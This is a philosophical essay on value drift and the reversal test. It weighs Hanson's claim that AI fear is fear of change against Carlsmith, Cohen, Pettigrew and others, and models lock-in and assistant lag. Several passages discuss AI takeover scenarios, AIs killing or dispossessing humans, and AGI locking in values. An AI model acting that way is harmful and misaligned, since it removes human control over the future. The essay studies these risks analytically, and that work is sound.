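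### The ancestors' vote

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that if people in the past had understood what changes were coming, most of them would probably have voted against most of those changes. Fifty years ago, for example, the public thought it could see a future with nuclear energy unusually vividly, and in effect voted against it. He thinks that if long-term change has been good on the whole, we owe this partly to our ancestors' ignorance. He fears that people who can now picture a future full of AI will vote to stop it, then the next big change, and so on until progress ends.

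Mowshowitz disputed the claim about ancestors. In Lantz's paraphrase, he said that an average ancient Greek brought to the present would be shocked at first, but would then see a lot of good in it and, on reflection, accept most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson replied that the Greek would dislike that we have abandoned his gods, stopped deferring to our elders, and come to care more about romance than about duty to our families. Aaronson thought Plato might find it all ordinary after ten years here.

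Hanson and Mowshowitz could both be right, Hanson about how people would vote on first seeing the future and Mowshowitz about how they would vote after living in it for a while. In Hanson's example, the public rejected a technology it thought dangerous, which is little evidence of how people would vote on a change in values.

The thought experiment gives some reason to suspect status quo bias. If an ancient Greek and a Victorian had each stopped moral change in their own time, they would have preserved very different values, so someone who wants to stop it today should be able to explain why she is in a better position than they were.

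But Hanson's argument gives us reason to distrust our own vote only if the ancestors' refusal was a mistake, and it matters by whose standard. If it was a mistake by their own standard, as Mowshowitz believes, then perhaps we should think for longer before we vote, but it doesn't follow that we should let change run its course.

### Carlsmith's reconstruction

Carlsmith breaks Hanson's critique into three steps:

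1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So their greater fear of AIs is an arbitrary preference for their own group.

He thinks the whole argument depends on the second step. Hanson supports that step with two kinds of reason, arguing that AIs will be more like us than people expect and that future humans will be less like us than people expect.

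Carlsmith finds the first of these under-argued. Hanson says that companies will design AIs to fit into roles humans now fill, but an AI could do a human's job well without sharing human values. Hanson also relies on laws and social pressure to restrain AIs as they restrain people, and Carlsmith doubts that these would still protect humans once AIs held most of the hard power. He adds that some fear of difference is justified. If Bob likes to murder people and his neighbours don't, they can reasonably want to keep him away from power.

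Carlsmith takes the claim about future humans more seriously, although he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. He thinks the claim, if true, is a reason to steer human value drift too.

Hanson might answer that we are glad the Greeks didn't control the future in this way. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we created a population that wanted as much suffering as possible, its members would be glad that we hadn't interfered. It would be better to ask whether the Greeks themselves, after full reflection, would be glad that they had left us alone. Hanson seems to think they would be horrified, yet he wants us to follow their example. By his own account, then, we should expect our descendants to horrify us even after we understand them completely.

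Hanson also objects that control wrongs the people controlled. In his 2012 comment he called those who would prevent all unwanted value change "value totalitarians", and said he was wary of the concentrated power they would need. Carlsmith replies that creating one person instead of another doesn't brainwash anyone. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. If a passer-by diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, the passer-by hasn't done anything to Sally's mind. Carlsmith admits to some discomfort about controlling what future people will value, and he thinks Hanson is right to point to it. His reply also doesn't address the worry about power, because anyone who could make such a choice for the whole world would be extremely powerful, even if they chose well.

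### Killing is not a faster form of drift

Lantz ends his account with his own objection that people who fear AI could say they are worried about immediate catastrophes, whereas drift concerns the distant future. A reader of *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* similarly complained that Hanson had not highlighted that all humans die in only one of the two futures.

Killing and value drift can each happen without the other. One village may massacre another for its land even though the two share the same values. Grandchildren may look after their elderly grandparents devotedly while rejecting everything they believe. So a person can object to AIs killing or dispossessing people whatever she thinks about the pace of moral change.

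One of Hanson's answers, in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, is that human descendants with different values might also revolt and take their elders' property, and perhaps their lives. In his 2023 Quillette essay, he argues that fear of punishment and disapproval, more than kindness, usually keeps people from doing this. Working adults could band together to kill all the retirees and take their property, but they don't, partly because whoever starts such a revolution may become the target of the next one.

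That deterrent is stronger for humans than it would be for AIs, because a thirty-year-old worker expects to be a retiree one day, whereas an AI will never become human. The deterrent would not vanish, though, since an AI might still worry that newer AIs would follow its example. As for the law, Lantz paraphrases an example Aaronson gave Hanson, of a Jewish person wondering whether to move back to Europe in the 1930s. Even if a country's laws looked acceptable at the time, she would have been wise to consider her neighbours' beliefs, because laws and culture change together.

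A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on different grounds, arguing that clever people could in principle unite against everyone else but don't think of themselves as a side, and that AIs might not either. Another commenter replied that if the AIs were not well aligned with human interests, other outcomes might look much the same to humans.

The scenario people fear most is a single AI that rapidly improves itself and takes over. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson put its probability at much less than one percent because it requires several developments that have each been rare. He also accepts that one AI acting alone would be less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of obsolete humans. If his estimate is right, people worry about this scenario far too much. But his estimate is a forecast about technology, and someone who thinks the probability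 is ten percent has a reason to oppose AI that doesn't depend on being used to the present.

### Which answers the argument challenges

Hanson's argument works best against one of the four patterns of answers to the reversal test, judging value change by its source. The man who would accept new attitudes to marriage from other people but not from AI companions has to say what is wrong with AIs. If his only reason is that they are not like us, Hanson's complaint is fair. But the man may have a better reason. Grace, for example, told Hanson that she would dislike a future in which something made a number in a ledger go up and nobody experienced anything. One can object to that future without favouring one's own group.

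The argument has little force against people who want values to change more slowly whatever the cause, because they hold humans and AIs to the same standard. In Quillette, Hanson grants that a proposal to stop changing, or to allow only widely approved changes, may be worth considering, and says only that AI isn't the fundamental problem. He still opposes such control because he fears that a civilisation which prevents large changes will never settle other stars and will slowly decay. That objection is about consequences and doesn't show that anyone is biased. Hanson is closest to the "speed up" pattern, although on the podcast The Trajectory he has warned that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt.

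People who want to keep the present pace are harder to classify. Someone who opposes faster change from AI but would not mind equally fast change in human culture has a double standard, and Hanson can ask them to explain it. If they oppose both, he can't accuse them of that inconsistency. The reversal test still applies, though, because they have not yet said why today's pace is better than a slightly slower one.

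## The view that values should change more slowly, or not at all

Someone who opposes faster value change and would welcome slower change passes the reversal test, but still needs to show that slower change would be better. People have given different reasons for thinking so, and not all of them support the same speed.

### Change that nobody has checked

Hanson thinks people worry too much about AI changing human values, but he worries a great deal about human culture changing them. On The Jim Rutt Show, he pointed out that people hesitate to replace a phone network or a legislature because so much else depends on it. Even more depends on a society's deepest values, yet societies change those with much less care.

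Hanson thinks value drift used to be less dangerous. A few centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each with its own culture. They lived close to starvation, with frequent epidemics and invasions, so a community that adopted harmful habits tended to lose out to others, whether or not anyone understood why a habit worked. *Our Big Oops* argues that these cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single worldwide elite culture. Because people are now healthy, rich and mostly at peace, cultures rarely die. The main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have much effect.

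Hanson calls the result cultural drift, a narrower idea than value drift. Some changes in a culture happen because better-adapted cultures win out, and others may be responses that humans evolved long ago, for instance to crowding or wealth. Cultural drift is whatever change remains, and he sees no reason to expect it to help a culture survive. He admits that one can't say much about any single change, but he guesses that a thousand of them together do harm. His reason, given in *Old Folks See Culture Change*, is that most possible cultures would be harsh and dysfunctional, and ours worked at first only because selection had been strong.

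Hanson looks at firms as a smaller case. Managers can fire almost anyone and stand to make a fortune if they keep a firm's culture healthy, but he says the culture usually gets worse anyway, and that most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones. The show's host, who had turned two companies around, guessed that turnarounds work about a third of the time. Hanson suspected that some of those successes weren't real. If managers with that much power usually fail with a few hundred people, it is hard to see who could succeed with a whole civilisation. But these are two men's impressions, and Hanson warns that large cultures may behave differently.

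Hanson argues in *Why Modernist Value Changes?* that technology could change very fast, mostly for the better, because people can test tools and business practices within a culture. Values are harder to test because a whole culture shares them. A farmer can try a new plough and compare his harvest with his neighbour's, but one household can't find out what happens when nobody feels obliged to look after their parents. As cultures grew larger, people learned more about tools but less about shared values, since there were fewer cultures to compare. Hanson thinks people saw technology improving, gave reason too much of the credit, and then trusted it to redesign their values as well.

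He also asked people in online polls which of sixteen possible causes had done most to change values in the modern era. Respondents ranked the decline of religious belief first and growing confidence in rational analysis second. This fits his account, but the polls measure only what his respondents believe. He says he would have preferred to poll historians but couldn't afford it.

Invented numbers can illustrate what Hanson's argument implies about the speed of change. Suppose a society can check four changes in its values each decade, keeping the good ones and reversing the bad ones. It gains 1 on average from each change it checks and loses ½ on average from each one it doesn't. If it makes four changes a decade, it gains 4. If it makes ten, it still gains 4 from the ones it checks but loses 3 from the other six, for a net gain of 1. Slowing down to four would be better than making ten,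 but stopping would be worse, because it would gain nothing. If it could check all ten changes, it would gain 10. Hanson's argument is therefore about the gap between the speed of change and the speed of checking, which a society can close by slowing down or by checking faster.

### Whether adaptive values are good values

The selection Hanson describes favours whatever helps a culture last, even if it is cruel. A kingdom can thrive by enslaving its neighbours. So even if the values of 1700 had survived strong selection, that wouldn't show they were good.

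*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, raises a related problem. Hanson expects that groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, may eventually replace the present world culture. The post objects that we would expect this from a healthy process of selection. The outcomes Hanson says he fears, such as centuries of little innovation and the loss of liberal values, are bad only by the standards of the culture that would disappear.

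Hanson replied in the comments that this was his point. People value things about their culture that they would lose if a very different one replaced it. In the same way, Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall. He takes an outside view only to show people that their culture is in danger.

This reply clarifies his position but creates a difficulty for him. Liberal values became widespread during the same few centuries in which he thinks selection weakened. If they are worth saving, then change under weak selection has produced at least one thing he values. He can answer that a culture may be pleasant to live in and still be unable to sustain itself. His main evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates, which is relevant because a culture whose members have too few children will shrink unless it attracts converts. But one commenter expected that people would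 return to having about two children each and that the Amish would produce liberal offshoots as they grew, though nobody can check either forecast yet.

People can also judge some changes without waiting to see whether a society grows or dies. When Britain banned its slave trade, people could tell at the time that the ban was good for those whom traders would otherwise have shipped. Hanson's worry is more convincing for values whose effects take generations to appear, such as those about how many children to have. It is a reason to slow changes in those values, but a much weaker reason to delay ending an obvious cruelty.

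### Hanson on culture and on AI

The same man finds fast cultural change frightening and thinks most fear of AI is a fear of change, which may seem odd. He didn't simply switch views, because he was still defending the one about AI in 2025, a year after the talk on cultural drift.

The two views are partly compatible. He complains that people who fear AI hold AIs to a stricter standard than their own descendants, but a person can reject that double standard and still worry about both. He could also say that AI may speed up checking as well as change. In the example above, if AI made everything happen fifty times faster, the society would make 500 changes a decade and check 200 of them, the same share as before. This fits his doubt about whether clock time matters.

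But Hanson thinks the main remaining check on human culture is differences in birth rates, and humans won't have children fifty times faster. AI systems could compete and replace one another that quickly. The survivors would be good at surviving among other AIs, and they might not care about anything people value now. Hanson told his critic that people should want to save what they value in their culture. If that is a reason to resist losing it to the Amish, it is also a reason to resist losing it to AIs. He can avoid this conflict only if he expects AIs to preserve more of it than the Amish would, or if he thinks trying to control AIs would do more harm than good.

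### Why present values look best to the people who hold them

In his reply to his critic, Hanson judges the future by present values. Taken further, this approach leads to a separate, more radical argument against value change.

In *Old Folks See Culture Change*, he asks why people fear mind control so much more than being lied to. He answers that people may later discover that a belief is false and correct it, but they won't want to reverse a change in their deepest values. For this reason, he says, people who design minds have long expected artificial minds to fight hard to keep their values fixed.

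A society might think that 10 percent of public spending should go to protecting animals. Suppose (s − 10)² measures how bad it finds a future in which the share is s percent. If its grandchildren come to favour 8 or 12 percent and spend accordingly, the measure is 4. It is zero only if they still favour 10 percent. The society is therefore at a local optimum, and a change in its values in either direction looks like a loss.

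The same holds for any values. Let v be a society's present values, U(x) how good a future x is by those values, and x(v) the future that people with values v would bring about. If x(v) is the best available future according to v, and people with other values would be no better at getting what they want, then U(x(v)) is at least as high as U(x(v′)) for any other values v′. The second condition may not hold, because a rich generation that cares a little less about animals might still do more for them than a poor one that cares more.

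The reversal test relies on the premise that a parameter is unlikely to be at its best level already. Bostrom and Ord were assuming a standard that doesn't change with the parameter. The premise is weaker here because the parameter itself sets the standard, so its current level is guaranteed to be best by that standard. Someone who thinks people should give animals neither more nor less weight than they do now can say that she is judging by the weight she gives them, so it is no coincidence that the current level seems right to her.

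But a society that favours 40 percent is also at a peak by its own standard, and so was a slaveholding society in 1800. The argument explains away the coincidence without giving anyone, including people who already doubt present values, a reason to think those values are correct.

The argument also supports a freeze rather than the present rate of change. Suppose the favoured share rises by r percentage points a decade. After t decades the measure of badness is (rt)², which is smallest when r is zero. At any speed above zero, slowing down is therefore better by present values. Anyone who uses the argument has to face the harms of value lock-in.

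The formula does help explain why someone might fear fast change much more than slow change. Near a smooth peak, small departures make things only slightly worse. After one decade, a drift of 1 point produces a loss of 1, while a drift of 10 points produces a loss of 100. So she may find ordinary drift hardly worth preventing, even though she would prefer less of it. After ten decades, however, the slower drift has also reached 10 points, and the loss is the same 100.

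Hanson says that in standard decision theory people update their beliefs but never their preferences. Yet in his own lifetime he has seen people change their views on marriage, religion, patriotism and homosexuality. If the theory is right, he concludes, these must have been subgoals that people revised to serve some deeper value that stayed the same. One candidate is the wish to be respected by one's associates, but he doubts that many people would be happy to accept that as their deepest value.

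A reader of *Why Modernist Value Changes?* who had studied decision theory objected that the theory requires a person to judge all the outcomes of one decision by the same values, but lets her use different values in different decisions. If she comes to think that her old values were mistaken, the change is welcome. This seems right, but the problem remains when she is deciding whether to change her values. She has to judge both outcomes by her current values, so she will usually prefer to keep them.

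People's current values won't always count a change as a loss, because people also have values about their values. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson told the philosopher Agnes Callard that inconsistency is one place to start doubting one's values. She answered that a person who criticises her own values in this way is relying on another of them, consistency. Suppose a woman thinks that hurting dogs is wrong and hurting pigs is fine, but can't find any difference that would justify this. If she cares about consistency, changing her mind about one of them is an improvement by her own standard. The argument for freezing values therefore works only for people who are sure that their values need no correction, or who don't care whether they do.

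### Giving weight to past and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects the idea that present values alone should decide the matter. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child and came to value it above almost everything once the child arrived. Someone who expects this change has to decide whether to choose by the values she has now or by those she would have later.

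Pettigrew answers by treating a person as a group of selves with different values. The present self makes the decisions for now but will soon hand that power to the next one. Her decisions affect future selves, so she should give their values some weight. She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. Pettigrew allows her to give her present values somewhat more weight than those of her other selves, and he admits that his view doesn't fix the exact weights.

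He thinks that similar problems arise when whole societies try to shape the far future. Suppose that grandparents favoured spending 4 percent on animals, the present generation favours 10 percent, and grandchildren will favour 20 percent whatever anyone does. If their views get weights of 20, 50 and 30 percent, the level that minimises the weighted badness is the weighted average, 11.8 percent. The present generation's favourite level no longer minimises it, so someone who opposes any increase has to answer the reversal test again.

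In this example the grandchildren's values are already settled, but if the present generation could choose them, weighing everyone's values might still favour a freeze. A freeze would fully satisfy the present generation and grandchildren who wanted 10 percent, and it would leave the grandparents less dissatisfied than a rise to 20 would. New parents are different because they often care more about their child than they ever cared about staying childless. On Pettigrew's view, a change in values may therefore be worth making if people will get more from living by the new values than they got from living by the old ones.

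Economists and philosophers have long worried about people who adapt to bad circumstances. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, discusses Amartya Sen's example of a dominated housewife who may come to accept her domination. Nebel argues that she still has reasons to want not to be dominated, and that her new preference doesn't make her life better. If so, future people's approval of their values is not enough to justify giving them those values, and we also have to consider what the values are.

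### Keeping valuable things because they exist

Both arguments so far assume that people should want the future that is best by some standard. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought there could be good reason to choose less than the best. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people should value some things as the particular things they are, and others because of a special relation to them. He also thinks people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

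Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain the first idea with Michelangelo's statue of David. Suppose he had carved it from a unique material and could make an even more beautiful statue of Eve only by destroying it. On Cohen's view he should leave David alone, because someone who would swap it for Eve cares only about the amount of beauty in the world and doesn't value David itself. They illustrate the second idea with a bride who may keep her wedding dress, although a finer one would be easy to get, because she has a history with this one.

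Cohen's view, which philosophers call conservatism about value, allows people to replace some things. Ralf Bader, reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that reprints the essay, describes the bias as not absolute, and Cohen held that justice always outweighs it.

Nebel applies Cohen's view to the reversal test. Raising or lowering human intelligence might destroy something valuable that now exists, such as a way of life. If Cohen is right, that loss is a reason to oppose both changes, even if the present level of intelligence isn't the best. Nebel says this only partly defends someone who opposes both, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss.

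The same reasoning can apply to values, since Nebel counts practices, traditions and cultures among the things worth preserving. Suppose new customs would make a community better off by 3 but destroy existing customs whose loss counts for 5. The community then has reason not to change. If the opposite change would also destroy more than it gained, the community is at a local optimum created by its history. If it had started with the other customs, it would have had reason to keep those. If the new customs made it better off by 8, it should adopt them and regret what it had lost.

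These losses differ from transition costs. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right without transition costs, by changing every road sign and adjusting every driver's memory. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left has no value in itself. But if the genie offered to replace someone's children with slightly better ones and adjust her memories, she would be right to refuse. Nebel uses the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more, but still has reason to wish he had kept the first ones.

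A preference for what exists is not status quo bias when the thing is valuable in its own right and the proposed change would destroy it rather than improve or add to it. The person should also be willing to give way when enough is at stake. Nebel uses "status quo bias" more broadly, for any preference that depends on a thing being the status quo, and calls these cases rational bias. He warns that people may use Cohen's principle to rationalise a preference they would have had anyway. He adds that the principle gives no reason to keep injustice, because injustice isn't valuable. When injustice exists alongside valuable things, as slavery did alongside the pyramids in ancient Egypt, he thinks that in most cases ending the injustice matters more than preserving those things.

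### Whether conservatism is itself a bias

In *Against Conservatism About Value*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that Cohen's principle turns status quo bias into a theory. We know that people irrationally favour the status quo, so we should expect them to find such a principle attractive whether or not it is true. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu have a similar suspicion and don't find Cohen's answer wholly persuasive.

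The experiments give some support to this objection. In one that Nebel mentions, people choosing the colour of a new car preferred whichever colour the experimenters had arbitrarily made the status quo. No car colour was a cherished part of anyone's life, so people evidently favour what exists even when there is nothing to conserve. But this is a weak reason to distrust Job's preference for his own children, because nobody thinks he would lose that preference if he reasoned more carefully.

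Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu offer a way to separate the two kinds of case. Suppose Michelangelo has just finished his statue of Eve when he thinks of an even better one he could make from the same material. There seems to be much less reason to save Eve than to save David, although both exist and are beautiful. They conclude that a shared history usually matters most, and that the worry about bias is more serious for the claim that existence alone matters. If they are right, a person has better grounds for preserving her community's long-standing customs than for preserving an opinion that most people adopted five years ago. Many of the values people call "present values" were probably adopted recently.

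Janhonen defends status quo bias without claiming that existing things have any special value. He thinks people judge first by feeling and look for reasons afterwards, and that unease about change evolved because it usually helped. A long-established practice is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while the consequences of a new one are unknown. So when someone can't explain why she prefers the present arrangement, he doesn't take this as proof that she is mistaken. He compares the bias to a natural caution that favours slow change over rapid change, and suggests that it may help societies find a midpoint between stagnation and upheaval.

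Janhonen challenges Bostrom and Ord's view of who has the burden of proof. He says it isn't obvious to him whether people should trust an instinct until somebody shows it does harm, or distrust it until somebody shows it helps. But people who opposed the abolition of slavery could also have appealed to instinctive unease, and he accepts that evolved feelings may not be ethically appropriate.

Janhonen and Hanson also disagree on a question of fact. If Janhonen is right, the instinct slows social change in general. Hanson says that Americans refuse to give up their customary units of measurement or daylight saving time, yet freely copy new moral values from people they admire. If that is accurate, the instinct is strongest where little is at stake, and people can't rely on it to keep values changing at a sensible speed.

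### Accepting ordinary drift and opposing faster drift

A conservative of Cohen's kind can accept the value drift that happens anyway, oppose faster drift, and still pass the reversal test if she welcomes slower drift. If each change in values destroys something worth keeping, the loss over a decade is proportional to the speed of change, so her reason to oppose faster change is also a reason to welcome slower change. To defend today's pace against a slower one, she needs a reason besides her conservatism.

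She might say that ordinary drift doesn't destroy anything. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity, though not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and his co-authors use the word "organic" for changes that respect existing value in this way. All Souls could install electricity without losing its identity, but it couldn't turn its chapel into a gym. Speed alone doesn't decide which changes are organic. An incongruous glass tower in the main quad would be just as bad if it took a century to build, and unobtrusive wiring would be fine even if it took only a week.

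They add that some radical changes may be impossible to make both quickly and organically, though they don't pursue the point. For example, if a congregation with sixty hymns replaces one a year, people always know nearly all the songs, and children learn most of them from their parents. After sixty years every hymn is new, but the tradition of singing together has never been interrupted. If the congregation replaces all sixty in one summer, it ends up with the same hymns but loses that continuity. Hanson asks why clock time should matter, and one answer is that people need time to pass a practice on.

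On this view, traditions break when values change faster than a certain speed. A conservative can accept any slower pace and oppose any faster one. But to object to even a slight acceleration, she would have to believe that today's pace is just below the breaking point, and she would need evidence for that.

A conservative also has a reason to oppose a complete freeze on values. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu suggest that people's readiness to improve themselves is part of what is valuable about human nature. If so, she should want to keep the existing practice of arguing about values and sometimes revising them, which a freeze would end.

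Past changes make her position harder to defend. The three philosophers note that average lifespans were once much shorter, and that losing those shorter lifespans seems to be no moral reason to object to the medicine that lengthened them. They infer that losing the present lifespan is no reason to object to extending it further. In the same way, someone who regrets nothing about how values changed between 1800 and today can't easily use conservatism to oppose the next change. She would be more consistent if she admitted that some of those changes, including good ones, destroyed things worth keeping. For example, many people gave up a religion that had organised their grandparents' lives, and she can regret that even if she thinks they were right to leave.

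She may also distinguish between improving something and replacing it. Pugh and his co-authors imagine a husband, Charles, who takes a drug to reduce his envy because it is ruining his marriage. His wife can welcome this out of loyalty to him, but leaving him for a less envious man would be disloyal. A conservative might see her grandchildren's reinterpretation of her religion as similar to Charles's treatment. If AI systems with their own values took over her community's decisions, even slowly, she could regard that as replacement. Hanson would answer that AIs are descendants too. But she would object just as much if another group of humans took over, however admirable their values, so her objection doesn't depend on AIs being strange.

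## The view that there is a best rate between freezing and rushing

Someone who opposes both faster and slower value change can answer the reversal test by giving a reason why each would be worse. The usual reasons are that a freeze would prevent people from correcting their moral mistakes, and that a rush would lead them to make new mistakes faster than they could notice or undo them. If both reasons are good, there is a best rate in between, although the present rate may be far from it.

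### What a freeze would make permanent

Suppose a society holds a hundred moral views and is 95 percent sure of each. If the views are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The society should expect about five to be wrong, though it doesn't know which, and freezing its views would preserve those errors.

There may also be moral questions that nobody has raised yet. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that help to govern. Nobody can specify everything they want at any one time, so the designers of such a system will leave something out. In 2026 they might give too little weight to whether digital minds can suffer. If people realize by 2050 that this matters a great deal, the system may be too entrenched to change.

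But allowing values to change helps only if the changes tend to remove mistakes. In the example, 95 views are right and five are wrong, so a society that changed its views at random would lose nineteen right views for every wrong one it corrected. To end up with fewer mistakes, it must be more than nineteen times as likely to give up a given wrong view as a given right one. People who think that argument and experience guide moral change may find it easy to believe that a society can meet this condition. Hanson, who thinks most value change is unguided, should find it much harder, and on his view a pause might help if the society used it to learn to recognise its mistakes.

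A society might not learn much during a long pause, though. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson told Katja Grace that people learn about many things only by doing them. He doubts that people in 1960 would have come up with much if they had thought about computers for twenty years before building any more. The same may be true of values. A society that had never let women practise medicine would know little about how they would do as doctors, however long it debated the question.

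A freeze could also happen by accident. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a theorem about people and AI systems that learn from each other. An AI system learns an opinion from its users and repeats it to them, and they treat it as new evidence even though it partly reflects what they told the system. If this loop amplifies itself, the whole group becomes permanently confident of something false. In a group of 101 members, this happens if the humans and the AI each give the other's reports more than a tenth of full weight. The paper adds that other forces pull people away from lock-in, and that nobody yet knows how these interact with the loop. The theorem is about beliefs, but many values depend on beliefs, such as beliefs about whether fish feel pain.

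### How values could be locked in

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares society to molten glass. People can still shape it, but it may cool and set in a beautiful or deformed shape, or shatter first. The academic blog Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes the passage and calls three of the claims behind it contentious: that society is relatively easy to shape now, that people can shape future values, and that historically an early period of flexibility gives way to rigidity.

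MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do more or less any intellectual work, might fix society's values in place. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that people can copy software very accurately, so an AGI and its goals could outlast any machine it runs on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument leaves open whether anyone will do this.

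The first people to try would not need such perfect control. A government that could hold power for fifty years might use that time to develop technology that let it hold power for five hundred. Forethought calls this kind of process "lock-in escape velocity" and considers it a reason to think lasting effects more likely than they first appear. Space might provide another mechanism. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one first could keep it indefinitely. Even if the owners later traded or gave away some systems, the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

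These arguments are speculative. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called this claim one of the two weakest points in his case and his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". If the claim is wrong, a freeze might end by itself after a few centuries. The freeze would still be terrible for anyone who lived under its mistakes, but the case against it would then be much closer to the case against any long delay.

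MacAskill would like to remove the possibility of lock-in, and to do so openly. He thinks this would prevent permanent mistakes and also discourage a race, because the fear of lock-in can itself make people rush. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he warns that people who expect someone else's values to be locked in will feel pressure to lock in their own first, and may neglect safety or use military force to stay ahead.

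### Why rushing would also be worse

Hanson's worry that societies change their values without checking the results is one reason to oppose faster change. When change is fast, people also can't tell which change caused which result. Suppose it takes about twenty years to see how a way of raising children turns out. If customs change every forty years, parents can compare children raised under the old customs with those raised under the new ones. If customs change every five years, every child grows up under four sets of them, and nobody can tell which set caused any harm.

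Scott Aaronson told Hanson that the rate of change was the key factor. He could accept a change of one percent per generation but not an abrupt takeover. In Lantz's paraphrase, Aaronson compared gradual change to his own life. He has little in common with himself at two, but he identifies with himself at thirty, who identified with himself at twenty, and so on back.

If each generation gave up one percent of the values it inherited, about half would remain after 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. Gradual change can therefore lead to very strange values, but each generation has time to argue with the next and influence what it becomes. This is less reassuring to someone who cares mainly about which values people eventually hold.

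Hanson replied that Aaronson's concern might then be about slowing change in general, not AI specifically. He also expected AI to change continuously, with each version only slightly different from the last. Aaronson said people worry about AI that improves itself because it seems to break this continuity. Perhaps both are right. If a hundred versions appeared within a year, each could closely resemble the one before, but a person who checked only once a year would see a large jump.

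People can guard against freezing and rushing at the same time. Forethought's *Better Futures* lists ways to keep humanity's options open, including making commitments explicitly temporary and slowing down the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI. A law that expires after thirty years unless renewed gives people time to see how it works without binding their grandchildren.

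### When to make a decision that nobody can undo

Some decisions are hard to reverse, such as the first rules for settling other star systems. People who decide later will know more, but they may also want different things. In a simple model with invented numbers, each generation of waiting makes the decision 5 points better because people have learned more. But waiting n generations also makes it 2n² points worse by the standards of people alive today, because values have changed.

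Waiting one generation is then worth 5 − 2 = 3 to people today, waiting two is worth 10 − 8 = 2, and waiting three is worth 15 − 18 = −3. They would therefore like their children to decide. But their children will want to leave the decision to their own children. Suppose the great-grandchildren have to decide if nobody has done so before. The grandchildren would gain 3 by leaving it to them, and the children would gain 2, so both would pass the decision on. People today can foresee this and would lose 3 by waiting that long, so they decide immediately, although they know the least and would have preferred to leave it to their children.

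If values drifted twice as fast, the loss from drift would be 8n², and waiting one generation would leave people worse off by 3, so everyone would want to decide at once. If values drifted half as fast, the loss would be n²/2, and people today would ideally wait five generations. Fast drift therefore gives people a motive to lock things in early, so someone who fears lock-in has a reason to oppose rushing as well as freezing.

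But the model doesn't show that the best speed of drift is above zero. It assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not their values drift, so by the standards of people today it would be best if values stood still and learning went on. Drift would look less harmful if later generations' values counted equally, because those generations would prefer to decide by their own standards. It would look better still if part of what people learned was what to value, because some of what the model counts as harm from drift would then be moral progress.

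### How AI assistants could hold values back

The equations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, make it possible to calculate how far an outdated assistant holds a person back. Let E be the values that would work best in present circumstances, V the values a person holds, and M her AI assistant's picture of those values. All three can have many dimensions, but a single scale is enough to see how the model works. At each step, the assistant and the person update as follows:

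M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

V(t+1) = V(t) + exploration + social influence + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

In the first equation, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its picture of the person's values and her actual values. In the second, exploration is a small random change, and social influence draws the person towards the average of her neighbours' values. The number α is the strength of alignment, which in this model is also how strongly the assistant draws her towards its picture of her. The number w is her responsiveness, or how strongly she adjusts to circumstances.

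To see what happens in the long run, take one person, leave out exploration and neighbours, and let circumstances move at a constant speed v. Eventually her values and the assistant's picture also move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant moves by λ times its distance from her values, so to keep up it must be v/λ behind them. It therefore pulls her back by αv/λ at each step. To move forward by v in spite of this, she needs a pull from circumstances of v + αv/λ. That pull is w times her distance from E, so her lag is

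v(1 + α/λ)/w.

The paper writes the same result as (α + λ)v/(λw). Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. Here are some examples with w = 0.05, the value the researchers use by default:

| Assistant | α | λ | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 20v |
| The paper's default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40v |
| Strongly aligned, updates quickly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40v |
| Strongly aligned, updates slowly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 220v |

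The effect depends on the ratio of α to λ. An assistant with an outdated picture of a person pulls her towards who she used to be, and a higher α strengthens that pull.

In all four rows, her values end up moving at speed v. They change more slowly while the assistant is making her fall further behind, but afterwards they change as fast as anyone else's. By that point, a researcher who measured only the rate of value change would see no difference between a person with no assistant and one who is 220v behind.

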